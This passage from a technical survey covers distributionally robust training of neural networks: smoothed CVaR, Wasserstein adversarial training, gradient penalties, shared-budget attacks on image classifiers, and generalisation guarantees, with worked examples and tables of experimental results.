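$$\Big(\frac{\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}}{n\kappa}\Big)^{2/3},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Ten times as much data lowers the bound by a factor of about 4.6, and ten times as many parameters raise it by about 2.2. The best known bound for ordinary private training with nonconvex losses has the same form.

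The theorem assumes losses between 0 and $U$, and only requires the weights to change at a bounded rate when $u$ is between $-U/\lambda$ and $U/\lambda$. This condition holds for every Cressie–Read order $1 < p \le 2$, and for orders above 2 if $\lambda > (p-1)U$. It also holds for $f(t) = |t-1|^p$ with $1 < p \le 2$, a case Xu and colleagues do not discuss. Their result then covers a penalty on the $p$-th power of the l_p distance between the likelihood ratios and one, but not a fixed l_p radius.

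A second algorithm handles the Kullback–Leibler penalty, the limit of the Cressie–Read family as $p \to 1$. In that case the best $\eta$ has a formula, and the penalised loss becomes

$$\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Big).$$

The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the average inside the logarithm, and it has the same bound.

Xu and colleagues tested both on a version of CIFAR-10 with only 100 images in each of five classes. With a budget of 0.5, the general method reached 56.3% accuracy and the Kullback–Leibler method 53.8%. Two earlier private min-max methods reached 41.8% and 43.1%, and a non-private robust method reached 67.6%. The advantage shrank as the budget grew. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, one of the earlier methods beat the general method at a budget of 10, by 90.4% to 89.4%.

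The privacy test is harder to reconcile with the theory. An attacker used the model's confidence to guess whether an image had been in the training set, and was scored by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The attack scored about 0.97 against the general method at every privacy budget from 0.1 to 10, and between 0.78 and 0.82 against the Kullback–Leibler method. If training and comparison images come from the same distribution, a budget of 0.1 with negligible $\delta$ limits this score to about 0.52. Either the implementation leaked more than the theorem allows or the attack exploited some other difference between the two groups of images, such as the imbalance present only in the training set.

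### Kinks at p = 1 and p = ∞

At the two extreme exponents, the weights jump when losses change order. With losses of 0, 1, 2 and 5 and CVaR at level 1/2, the examples with losses 2 and 5 each get half the weight. If the second example's loss rises from 1 to just above 2, the third example's half moves to it all at once, and the gradient jumps too.

Jin and colleagues smooth the CVaR objective by replacing $f^*$ with

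$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1-\alpha+\alpha e^u), \qquad u = \frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}.$$

Its derivative rises gradually from 0 to $1/\alpha$, whereas the original weight jumps between these values. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the weight is 1 at $u = 0$, 25 at $u \approx 3.9$ and close to 50 for much higher losses. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the solution approaches that of ordinary CVaR.

Because these weights cannot exceed $1/\alpha$, plain stochastic gradient descent suffices, with a total of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-6}$ for an earlier smoothing by Soma and Yoshida. The bound also grows as $\alpha^{-3}$, so focusing on a tenth as many examples can make it 1,000 times as large. In the age and CIFAR-10 experiments with $\alpha = 0.02$, training on the original CVaR produced many spikes, and training on the smoothed version ended with a clearly lower CVaR. Zhang and colleagues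 apply their constrained algorithm to the same smoothed divergence with a fixed radius, with a total of order $\varepsilon^{-9}$.

These results extend easily to the l_∞ ball of likelihood ratios, whose robust loss is a CVaR or, for $\rho < 1$, a mixture of the mean loss and a CVaR. In the mixture, one can smooth the CVaR and leave the mean unchanged.

The l_1 ball is harder. Its robust loss combines a CVaR with the single highest loss, which is itself CVaR at level $1/n$. Levy and colleagues smooth CVaR slightly differently, with an error of at most $\lambda\log(1/\alpha)$ at level $\alpha$. For the highest of a million losses, that is about $14\lambda$, so a small $\lambda$ gives an accurate approximation. But with batches of 128, the example with the highest loss out of a million appears only about once in 7,800 batches. If its loss is far above all the others, the gradient is close to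 the ordinary one in almost every batch and enormous in the few that contain that example.

Subgradient methods avoid smoothing. At a kink, they pick any weights that attain the maximum and use the corresponding weighted gradient, called a subgradient. For convex losses, Levy and colleagues note that this works with any uncertainty set and takes order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps, each using the whole dataset.

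Some of this theory still holds when the losses are nonconvex. If the gradient of every loss changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, adding $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ makes each loss convex. Because the worst-case weights sum to one, adding the same term also makes the robust loss convex, whatever the exponent of the l_p set. Functions that become convex when such a term is added are called weakly convex.

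For such functions, Jin and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Davis and Drusvyatskiy that projected stochastic subgradient descent converges to a stationary point of the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of the function. A nearly stationary point of the envelope is close to a point where the original function has a small subgradient, which is a useful meaning of "stationary" near a kink. The method needs unbiased subgradients. Exact worst-case weights on the full dataset provide them, but weights computed on a mini-batch give subgradients that are unbiased only for the batch objective.

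## Training when the set changes the inputs

Training with a Wasserstein ball requires finding the worst inputs as well as the best parameters. In a ball of order $k$ and radius $\varepsilon$, the average of $\|X'-X\|_p^k$ is at most $\varepsilon^k$, where $X$ is a nominal input and $X'$ is the input it moves to. Work on neural networks usually keeps the labels fixed by treating points with different labels as infinitely far apart.

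### One budget for all examples

At order infinity each input has its own limit, and the robust loss is the objective of adversarial training:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|x'-x_i\|_p\le\varepsilon} \ell(\theta; x', y_i).$$

At a finite order the examples share a budget, so an adversary can save on some and spend more on others.

Take two examples, A and B, and a radius of 0.1. Moving A raises its loss by 3 per unit of distance, and moving B raises its loss by 1. The worst moves are as follows.

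| Order $k$ | Move of A | Move of B | Increase in the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.134 | 0.045 | 0.224 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.300 |

Staib and Jegelka proved in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2017) that the robust loss at a finite order is never below that of adversarial training with the same radius, because moving every input by at most $\varepsilon$ stays within the shared budget. The worst case at a finite order may also split one example's probability between two places, but the effect on the robust loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

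Staib and Jegelka trained networks on MNIST handwritten digits with a shared budget. As the order rose from 2 to 7, the distances that individual images moved clustered around the radius of 0.1, and the test error approached that of one-step adversarial training. Multi-step adversarial training did best overall, but the test attacks limited each image separately, which favours networks trained with the same kind of limit.

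### A price on distance

The shared budget seems to require choosing all $n$ moves together. Duality removes this difficulty by putting a price $\gamma \ge 0$ on each unit of cost. For any distribution in the ball,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;X',Y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;X',Y)-\gamma\|X'-X\|_p^k\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\|X'-X\|_p^k.$$

The last term is at most $\gamma\varepsilon^k$. The other term on the right is at most the average over the training examples of

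$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_i,y_i) = \sup_{x'}\big\{\ell(\theta;x',y_i)-\gamma\|x'-x_i\|_p^k\big\}.$$

Every price therefore gives an upper bound on the robust loss. For continuous losses and costs, the best price makes the bound exact, a theorem that Sinha and colleagues take from Blanchet and Murthy:

$$\text{robust loss} = \inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\varepsilon^k+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_i,y_i)\Big\}.$$

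For A and B at order 2, an example with slope $s$ gains $sd-\gamma d^2$ from a move of length $d$. The best move is $s/(2\gamma)$, which gains $s^2/(4\gamma)$. The dual objective adds $0.01\gamma + 5/(4\gamma)$ to the average loss. This added term is smallest at $\gamma\approx11.2$, where the moves and the increase of 0.224 match the table.

With $\gamma$ fixed, the objective is a plain average over examples. A random batch of any size therefore gives an unbiased gradient if we can find the worst inputs, whereas worst-case weights computed on a batch give a biased one. However, we no longer choose the radius directly, and Staib and Jegelka point out that no closed formula gives the right $\gamma$ for a desired radius. One could train $\gamma$ too, since the derivative of the dual objective with respect to $\gamma$ is $\varepsilon^k$ minus the average $k$th power of the distance the inputs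 currently move. But training might lower $\gamma$ until the worst inputs become hard to find.

### When gradient ascent finds the worst input

Computing $\phi_\gamma$ still requires a search over inputs. Sinha and colleagues make this search easy by using the squared l_2 distance as the penalty for moving an input and giving it a large weight $\gamma$. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most $\beta_x$. The loss can then curve upwards by at most $\beta_x$ in any direction, while the term $-\gamma\|x'-x\|_2^2$ curves downwards by $2\gamma$. If $2\gamma>\beta_x$, their sum is strongly concave: it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere and has a single maximum. They state the condition as $\gamma>\beta_x$ because they allow any function with a curvature of at least 1 in place of the squared distance.

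Gradient ascent with step size $1/(2\gamma)$ replaces $x'$ with $x+\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x',y)/(2\gamma)$. When $x'$ changes, the new point changes by at most $\beta_x/(2\gamma)$ times as much. At $\gamma=\beta_x$, each step therefore at least halves the distance to the maximum, and 15 steps shrink it by a factor of more than 30,000.

Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw an example from the training data.
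2. Start at its input and run gradient ascent on the loss minus $\gamma$ times the cost.
3. Take a gradient step on the parameters, using the loss at the perturbed input.

As with worst-case weights, the third step can treat the perturbed input as a constant. With 15 ascent steps, this training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, a slowdown similar to that of other forms of adversarial training.

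For nonconvex losses, Sinha and colleagues bound the average squared gradient norm over $T$ steps. Up to constants that do not depend on $T$ or $\gamma$, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac1T\Big(\beta+\frac{C^2}{\gamma-\beta_x}\Big)}+\frac{C^2}{\gamma-\beta_x}\,\zeta.$$

Here $\beta$ bounds how fast the parameter gradient changes as the parameters move, $C$ bounds how fast either gradient changes as the other argument moves, and $\zeta$ is the error of the inner maximisation. The first term shrinks with longer training, at the usual rate for stochastic nonconvex training, but the second does not. Lowering $\gamma$ from $2\beta_x$ to $1.1\beta_x$ makes both fractions ten times as large.

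### The robustness certificate

Because every price gives an upper bound, the quantity that training minimises also certifies the finished network. With high probability, Sinha and colleagues prove, the following holds for all parameters, radii and prices at once:

$$\text{robust loss around the true distribution}\;\le\;\gamma\varepsilon^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\text{error}.$$

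Ignoring the error term, the penalty $\gamma\approx11.2$ for A and B certifies an increase of at most $0.112+11.2\,\varepsilon^2$. This bound is exact at $\varepsilon=0.1$, but at $\varepsilon=0.2$ it gives 0.56, while the true worst case is 0.45. The certificate is valid at every radius and tightest at the radius that the worst-case moves reach.

The error term is more troublesome because it grows roughly like $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ parameters, which is about 4 for a million parameters and 60,000 images, ignoring constants. Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical uses. A certificate for a fixed set of test examples avoids this term. The sum of $\gamma\varepsilon^2$ and the average of $\phi_\gamma$ on those examples bounds their average loss under any attack within the budget. This works only if the search finds the true maximum, not just a local one.

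On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for which the inner problem was strongly concave on 98% of the training images. They compared their method with ordinary training and three kinds of adversarial training, matched to the same l_2 radius. All the networks classified at least 99% of clean test images correctly, and the network trained with their method made the fewest errors under strong l_2 and l_∞ attacks. When they halved the penalty on perturbing the inputs, the inner problem was no longer strongly concave for over 10% of the images, and the differences between the methods became less clear. Networks trained against large l_∞ perturbations resisted large attacks better than those trained with the new method, but small ones worse.

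The method also works outside classification. In the cart-pole task, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 400 steps. The robust agent learned from perturbed versions of each next state, and then it and a non-robust agent were tested under altered physics.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, average steps | Robust agent, average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
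| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The robust agent never saw these environments in training, so its performance in them is better evidence of protection against distribution shift than a test on slightly perturbed digits.

### Where the guarantee stops

The condition on $\gamma$ allows only small perturbations. At the maximum, the gradient of the loss equals $2\gamma(x'-x)$, so the input moves by $\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2/(2\gamma)$, which is less than $\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2/\beta_x$. If the gradient norm is 1 and $\beta_x$ is 100, the input moves by less than 0.01. The method still runs when $\gamma$ is too small to meet the condition, but Sinha and colleagues then regard it as just another heuristic.

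With rectified linear units, no value of $\gamma$ provides the guarantee. The two-unit loss from the background section, $\max(0,\delta)+2\max(0,-\delta)$, has a kink at zero. Subtracting $\gamma\delta^2$ leaves one peak at $1/(2\gamma)$ and another, four times as high, at $-1/\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ brings the peaks closer together but never merges them. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth activations such as exponential linear units.

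Even for a smooth network, $\beta_x$ is hard to bound. Multiplying bounds for the separate layers gives a product that grows quickly with depth. If each of ten layers can double distances, the bound on the slope alone is 1,024, even if the network is much less steep. Sinha and colleagues suggest computing the curvature at each training input. This is a useful check, but it does not cover the inputs in between, and the curvature changes during training.

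The guarantee also requires the cost to curve upwards in every direction, which the squared l_p norm does only when $1<p\le2$. At the displacement $(1,t)$ its value is $(1+|t|^p)^{2/p}$, which has no curvature at $t=0$ when $p>2$. The l_∞ norm, the usual choice for attacks on images, is the extreme case, because it depends only on the most altered pixel. For this norm, Sinha and colleagues offer only a heuristic.

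### A penalty on the input gradient

For small radii there is a way to avoid the search altogether. A small move $\delta$ changes the loss by about $\nabla_x\ell\cdot\delta$, which Hölder's inequality bounds by $\|\nabla_x\ell\|_{p^*}\|\delta\|_p$. Each example therefore has a slope equal to the dual norm of its gradient, just as A and B had slopes of 3 and 1. Applying Hölder's inequality again, this time across examples, gives the best way to share the budget. With $k^*=k/(k-1)$, the robust loss is

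$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\varepsilon\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)\|_{p^*}^{k^*}\Big)^{1/k^*}+o(\varepsilon),$$

where $o(\varepsilon)$ is an error that becomes negligible relative to $\varepsilon$ as the radius shrinks. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, state this result for orders above 1 and losses of bounded steepness. At order infinity the penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the average slope, and at order 2 it is $\varepsilon$ times the root mean square. For A and B these are 0.200 and 0.224, as before.

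For images, the exponent $p$ strongly affects how much a perturbation can raise the loss. Suppose an image has 3,072 input values and the loss has a slope of 0.001 in each. The l_1 norm of the gradient is then 3.07 and the l_2 norm is 0.055. An l_∞ perturbation of 8/255, a common test size, can raise the loss by about 0.096, while an l_2 perturbation of 0.5 can raise it by about 0.028.

A related penalty bounds the robust loss at any radius. Suppose the loss never changes by more than $\Lambda$ per unit of l_p distance. Then at order 1, with $\gamma=\Lambda$, no move raises the loss by more than $\gamma$ times the distance moved, so $\phi_\gamma$ equals the ordinary loss. The robust loss is therefore at most the average loss plus $\varepsilon\Lambda$. The bound also holds for higher orders, because their balls are smaller. But $\Lambda$ depends on the steepest point anywhere in the input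 space, which may be far from any real image.

The gradient penalty has the opposite weakness, since it depends only on the slope at the training inputs. A loss of $100\delta^2$ has zero slope at $\delta=0$, so the penalty is zero, yet a move of 0.1 raises the loss by 1. Training can reduce the penalty by flattening the loss at the training inputs while leaving it steep nearby. Bai and colleagues used the approximation to estimate a lower bound on accuracy under attack, which took about half a second for 100 images, compared with 401 seconds for a full attack on the same kind of network. But the approximation failed for some networks at a radius of 8/255, where the estimated lower bound was above the measured accuracy.

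*DRO-Augment Framework* (Hu, Mukherjee and Paschalidis, 2025) adds a gradient penalty to data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images. The paper's theory assumes a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ and leaves an error of order $1/n$. For 60,000 images, $1/\sqrt n$ is about 0.004. The training algorithm uses the average gradient norm, which corresponds to an uncertainty set of order infinity, whatever order the theory starts from. The average has a practical advantage, because a batch gives an unbiased estimate of it but tends to underestimate a root mean square.

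The table gives accuracy under l_∞ attacks of size 8/255 for three augmentation methods.

| Augmentation | MNIST, alone | MNIST, with penalty | Fashion-MNIST, alone | Fashion-MNIST, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 30.5% | 37.5% | 18.4% | 23.2% |
| AugMix | 52.6% | 58.9% | 25.0% | 30.9% |
| NoisyMix | 72.8% | 80.9% | 28.7% | 33.5% |

The penalty helped in every case, but the comparison omits adversarial training, the obvious alternative for this kind of attack. The baseline without augmentation is also suspicious. It scored 9.74% on MNIST at all three attack sizes, exactly the share of eights in the test set, so it may have classified every image as an 8. On images with blur, noise and other common corruptions, the penalty raised average accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points.

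### Attacks with a shared budget

A shared budget matters most when some images are much easier to attack than others. Suppose the network misclassifies one image after a move of 0.05 and another after a move of 0.13. With a separate limit of 0.1 per image, only the first attack succeeds. With a shared budget of order 2 and radius 0.1, both succeed, because the root mean square of the two moves is 0.098.

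Bai and colleagues turned the gradient formula into such an attack. At order 2, each image moves a distance proportional to the dual norm of its gradient. After every step, a projection brings the whole set of images back within the budget. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps rising after an image is misclassified, so an attack that maximises it uses up budget on images the network already gets wrong. To avoid this, Bai and colleagues use a loss that stays at zero for those images.

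They attacked 60 published networks that their developers had trained to resist l_∞ perturbations of CIFAR-10 images, and 20 trained to resist l_2 perturbations.

| Norm and radius | Average accuracy, separate limits | Average accuracy, shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| l_∞, 8/255 | 57.66% | 45.46% |
| l_2, 1/2 | 75.78% | 61.69% |

With cross-entropy, the shared-budget l_∞ attack left 61.32% accuracy, so it was weaker than the standard attack despite having more freedom. Even the better attack may not find the worst case, so the true robust accuracy may be lower still. Some drop was inevitable because the shared-budget ball contains the standard one, but the size of the drop means that many images must lie so close to a decision boundary that attacking them leaves plenty of budget for the rest.

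Two years later, Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, trained against these attacks. They fixed the radius instead of the penalty $\gamma$, because a given $\gamma$ may not correspond to the desired radius. With a fixed radius, the examples again share one budget, so the right share for one batch depends on the gradients of all the others. The method estimates the root mean square gradient norm of the training set from a random 10% of it, then gives each batch a budget in proportion to that batch's own root mean square gradient norm.

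They fine-tuned five published networks for up to 20 epochs, using only the original CIFAR-10 images and an l_∞ radius of 8/255.

| Original training data | Clean accuracy | Separate limits | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only, first network | 84.92 → 83.71% | 57.05 → 59.99% | 42.99 → 50.53% |
| CIFAR-10 only, second network | 86.54 → 85.44% | 60.14 → 62.12% | 43.76 → 53.42% |
| Extra photographs | 89.48 → 85.93% | 66.44 → 63.39% | 50.99 → 52.14% |
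| 20 million synthetic images, first network | 92.16 → 88.88% | 70.92 → 68.71% | 53.16 → 58.02% |
| 20 million synthetic images, second network | 92.44 → 91.45% | 70.62 → 69.19% | 52.14 → 55.93% |

All five networks improved against the shared budget, but the three that had used extra data became less accurate under separate limits. Bai and colleagues suggest training on both objectives from the start, which would require much more computation. The training and test attacks were of the same kind, so a different attack might reveal weaknesses not reflected in these figures.

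### Random perturbations and noisy training

Sampling offers a way to handle larger radii without a concave inner problem. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, replace the largest loss within each example's ball by

$$\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_U\big[e^{\ell(\theta;x+U,y)/\lambda}\big],$$

where $U$ is a random perturbation, uniformly distributed over the ball of radius $\varepsilon$. This is the Kullback–Leibler penalty from the previous section, applied to perturbed copies of one input instead of to the training examples. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the value approaches the true maximum.

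Training draws several perturbations of each image and gives higher weight to those with higher losses. A finite sample again gives a biased gradient, which Wang and colleagues handle with a multilevel estimator like that of Levy and colleagues. For bounded losses that are smooth in the parameters, they prove convergence to a stationary point at the usual nonconvex rate, up to logarithmic factors. The loss need not be smooth in the input, and the radius can be large. This nonconvex result covers only the Kullback–Leibler penalty.

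Random directions are rarely close to the worst one. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and in an l_2 ball of that dimension the slope along a random perturbation is typically about 1/28 of the steepest slope. Wang and colleagues prove that the method penalises the variance of these random slopes when $\lambda$ is large relative to $\varepsilon$, and approaches the ordinary gradient penalty only when $\lambda$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon$. Their MNIST experiments used $\varepsilon=0.45$ and $\lambda=0.9$. With these values and a linear loss whose l_2 slope is 1, the true worst case adds 0.45 to the loss, whereas the softened version adds about 0.00014.

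The trained networks nevertheless made fewer errors than networks from ordinary or adversarial training on three small-image datasets, especially under large attacks. Given the gap above, much of the benefit probably comes from smoothing the loss over random noise. On the cart-pole task with a pole twice as heavy, the softened method raised the average episode length from 188 to 394 steps.

All these methods aim at a stationary point. Neufeld, Ng and Zhang (2024), in *Robust SGLD Algorithm for Solving Non-Convex Distributionally Robust Optimisation Problems*, aim instead at the global minimum. Their algorithm uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to every parameter update to help it leave poor local minima. They prove that the expected robust objective comes within any chosen tolerance of its minimum, even for nonconvex losses.

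The objective penalises the squared transport cost and the size of the parameters. The algorithm searches for the worst inputs by placing a grid over a bounded input space and taking a softened maximum over the grid points. This is practical for a few variables but not for images, since a grid with only ten values per pixel would have $10^{784}$ points for an MNIST image. The proof of the global guarantee also assumes that the parameter gradient stays bounded however large the parameters become, which is generally false for deep networks. When Neufeld and colleagues used the method to choose a portfolio of financial assets, it outperformed the non-robust version for suitable penalties.

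### Combining several norms

A single l_p ball often includes perturbations that other knowledge would rule out. For a training example with two pixels, where the loss has slopes of 3 and 1 in the pixel values, an l_∞ ball of radius 0.1 allows the loss to increase by 0.400, and an l_2 ball of radius 0.12 allows 0.379. If both limits hold, the worst perturbation is about (0.1, 0.066) and the increase is 0.366, so the intersection is less pessimistic than either ball alone.

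*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* develops a general method for such intersections, in which each Wasserstein ball can have its own centre, order and norm. The paper uses order infinity for data with bounded measurement noise, order 2 for data from a shifted population, and total variation for data with outliers.

Intersections are hard to compute. Deciding whether an intersection of order-2 balls contains any distribution is NP-hard when the numbers of balls and dimensions can grow. Exact methods involve every combination of one sample per source, so three sources with 1,000 samples each give a billion combinations.

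The paper avoids these combinations by splitting the problem. In the case of two sets $\mathcal{U}_1$ and $\mathcal{U}_2$, any distribution $Q$ in both satisfies, for every function $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\tfrac12\ell+h\big]+\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\tfrac12\ell-h\big] \le \sup_{Q_1\in\mathcal{U}_1}\mathbb{E}_{Q_1}\big[\tfrac12\ell+h\big]+\sup_{Q_2\in\mathcal{U}_2}\mathbb{E}_{Q_2}\big[\tfrac12\ell-h\big].$$

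Each worst case on the right involves only one set. The exact version allows very general linking functions, while the practical version restricts them to a family with finitely many coefficients, which training can adjust along with the network. The bound is provably tighter than the one obtained by merging the sets into one larger set. For balls of order 1 with a common centre, one such merger leads to the elastic net, which combines l_1 and l_2 penalties. The new bound improves on it.

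For weakly convex losses, the paper gives subgradient methods that find approximate stationary points. With a neural network, even after the problem is split, each Wasserstein ball still requires a search for the worst inputs, which is the difficulty Sinha and colleagues faced. In a classification experiment, the method's shortfall from the best achievable result was roughly half that of training on a single set. That experiment combined noisy moments with histograms, so it did not test whether intersecting balls in different input norms helps.

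## What is guaranteed on unseen data

Papers on robust training prove three kinds of result about a trained model that are easy to confuse. Let $R(\theta; P)$ be the robust loss when the uncertainty set is centred on $P$. Let $P_n$ be the empirical distribution of the $n$ training examples, $P_0$ the distribution they came from, and $\hat\theta$ the parameters that training returns.

| Claim | Statement | Does the loss have to be convex in $\theta$? |
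|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | The gradient of $R(\theta; P_n)$ is nearly zero at $\hat\theta$ | No, but without convexity $\hat\theta$ may be far from the minimum |
| Sampling | $R(\hat\theta; P_n)$ is close to $R(\hat\theta; P_0)$ | No |
| Shift | $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\hat\theta; Z)] \le R(\hat\theta; P_0)$ for every $Q$ in the set around $P_0$ | No |

The shift claim follows directly from the definition of the robust loss as a maximum. The convergence theorems of the last two sections mostly concern the optimisation claim. *Distributionally Robust Learning with Weakly Convex Losses*, for example, uses a set of likelihood ratios that lies inside an l_∞ ball around one. Its algorithm finds a nearly stationary point of the Moreau envelope using on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples, even if the loss is nonconvex and has kinks.

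The sampling and shift claims together bound the expected loss on future data. If the robust loss on the training set is 0.50 and differs from its population value by at most 0.05, the expected loss is at most 0.55 under every distribution in the set around $P_0$. This bound holds however training found $\hat\theta$, even if $\hat\theta$ is not a stationary point.

Many papers instead bound the excess risk, which compares $\hat\theta$ with the best possible parameters. If the sampling error is at most $e$ for all parameters, then

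$$R(\hat\theta; P_0) - \min_\theta R(\theta; P_0) \;\le\; 2e + \Big[R(\hat\theta; P_n) - \min_\theta R(\theta; P_n)\Big].$$

The bracketed term is zero if training finds a global minimum. For a neural network, its size is usually unknown, and a small gradient does not guarantee that it is small.

The sampling error has to be small for all parameter values at once because training chooses $\hat\theta$ using the same data. If each of 1,000 models has a 1% chance of looking much better on the sample than it really is, at least one may well do so, and training will favour it. Duchi and Namkoong deal with this by covering the space of models with a finite number of representatives. For a network with $m$ parameters and a set with $p = 2$, their error bound contains the factor $\sqrt{2m\log(2n)/n}$. With a million parameters and 60,000 examples, this factor is about 20, and it is multiplied by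 a constant of more than 100. The theorem applies to such a network, but the bound is far larger than any realistic loss.

### When the set contains the true distribution

One kind of bound does not depend on the number of parameters, so it applies equally to a linear model and a network with ten billion parameters. If the uncertainty set around the sample contains $P_0$, the robust loss on the sample is at least the true expected loss for any model. Kuhn and colleagues state that if the set contains $P_0$ with probability at least $1-\eta$, then with the same probability the bound holds for all parameter values simultaneously.

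This coverage argument also limits what robustness costs. Let $\theta_0$ be the best parameters for $P_0$, and suppose training finds the global minimum of the robust loss. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(\hat\theta; Z)] \le R(\hat\theta; P_n) \le R(\theta_0; P_n).$$

The robust model's expected loss therefore exceeds that of $\theta_0$ by at most the amount by which the loss of $\theta_0$ can rise within the uncertainty set, plus the sampling error for $\theta_0$ alone. The second inequality can fail at a stationary point that is not a global minimum.

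Reweighting sets around a finite sample almost never satisfy the coverage condition. Every distribution in such a set puts all its probability on the $n$ training examples, whereas a continuous distribution gives those examples a total probability of zero, so increasing the radius does not help. The full total variation set allows new inputs, but the total variation distance between an empirical distribution and a continuous one is always 1, the maximum, so only a set containing every distribution would cover $P_0$. For discrete data, coverage is possible once every outcome has appeared in the sample, but an outcome with probability 0.001 is missing from 1,000 examples about 37% of the time.

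A transport set can cover a continuous distribution because it lets probability move from the training inputs to the inputs between them. The distance it must move falls slowly in high dimensions. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the unit cube in $d$ dimensions, with distances in the l_∞ norm. Balls of radius $s$ around the training inputs fill a volume of at most $n(2s)^d$. If this volume is below one half, at least half the probability has to travel further than $s$. That is the case for every $s$ below

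$$\tfrac12 (2n)^{-1/d}.$$

With 60,000 examples and 784 dimensions, this distance is 0.49, even though every point of the cube is within 0.5 of its centre. Handwritten digits fill only a small part of the cube, so their distances should be smaller.

Kuhn and colleagues quote a theorem of Fournier and Guillin that, for light-tailed distributions in $d > 2$ dimensions, a radius of order $n^{-1/d}$ is enough for coverage. They add that this rate is essentially optimal. Halving the radius takes $2^d$ times as many examples, which is 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions and about $10^{236}$ times for a 784-pixel image.

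Coverage also fails in many transport sets for neural networks because they hold labels fixed. Every distribution in such a set has the sample's label frequencies. These almost always differ slightly from the true frequencies, so the set doesn't contain $P_0$ at any finite radius.

### Transport sets with a smaller radius

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) points out that the bound holds if the uncertainty set contains the true distribution $P_0$, but can also hold when $P_0$ lies far outside the set. The robust loss only has to exceed the true loss for the models under consideration.

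Normally distributed inputs show how large the difference can be. Let $P_0$ be standard normal in $d$ dimensions, and let the loss of one fixed model change by at most $\Lambda$ per unit of l_2 distance. By a standard concentration inequality, the probability that the sample average falls short of the true mean by more than

$$\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\eta)}{n}}$$

is at most $\eta$, in any dimension. A Wasserstein ball of order 1 raises the average loss by up to $\varepsilon\Lambda$, and by exactly this amount if the loss keeps its steepest slope far from the data. In that case a radius of $\varepsilon = \sqrt{2\log(1/\eta)/n}$ is enough. For 60,000 examples and $\eta = 0.05$ it is 0.01. To cover $P_0$ in 784 dimensions, the radius would have to exceed 30, because a new input is typically that far from even the nearest training example.

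Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, turns this idea into a general theorem for orders from 1 to 2. With a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$, and with high probability,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(\theta; Z)] \le R(\theta; P_n) + \text{an error of order } 1/n$$

for all $\theta$ at once, up to logarithmic factors. The proof compares two quantities that both depend on how steep the loss is. A steep loss makes the sample average less reliable, but it also makes the robust loss rise further above that average.

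Earlier work had reached the $1/\sqrt n$ rate in narrower settings. Gao credits Blanchet and co-authors with a result that holds as $n$ grows and the dimension stays fixed, and Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and co-authors with a result for linear models. A linear model depends on only one linear combination of the inputs, so the relevant dimension is one. Kuhn and colleagues describe an extension to models that depend on $j$ linear combinations, with a rate of $n^{-1/j}$ for $j > 2$.

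Gao's approximation at order 2 requires the gradient of the loss to change at a bounded rate as the input changes, which excludes rectified linear units, and it leaves an error of order $1/n$. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) proves that, with high probability, the robust loss is an upper bound on the expected loss on unseen data, without an error term, and extends the result to distribution shift at test time. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) obtains exact bounds for arbitrary transport costs and for deep networks with nonsmooth activations.

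Uniform bounds with a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ largely avoid the coverage argument's dependence on the input dimension. Unlike the coverage argument, however, they depend on the complexity of the model class, which is a drawback for large networks. The error term in the certificate of Sinha and colleagues has the same dependence.

A radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ is also a threshold in the asymptotic theory. According to Kuhn and colleagues, Blanchet and Shapiro showed that a radius shrinking faster than this has a negligible effect compared with sampling error. At this rate, robustness acts as a regulariser of the same size as the sampling error. If the radius shrinks more slowly, the shape of the uncertainty set dominates.

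### Confidence bounds for reweighting sets

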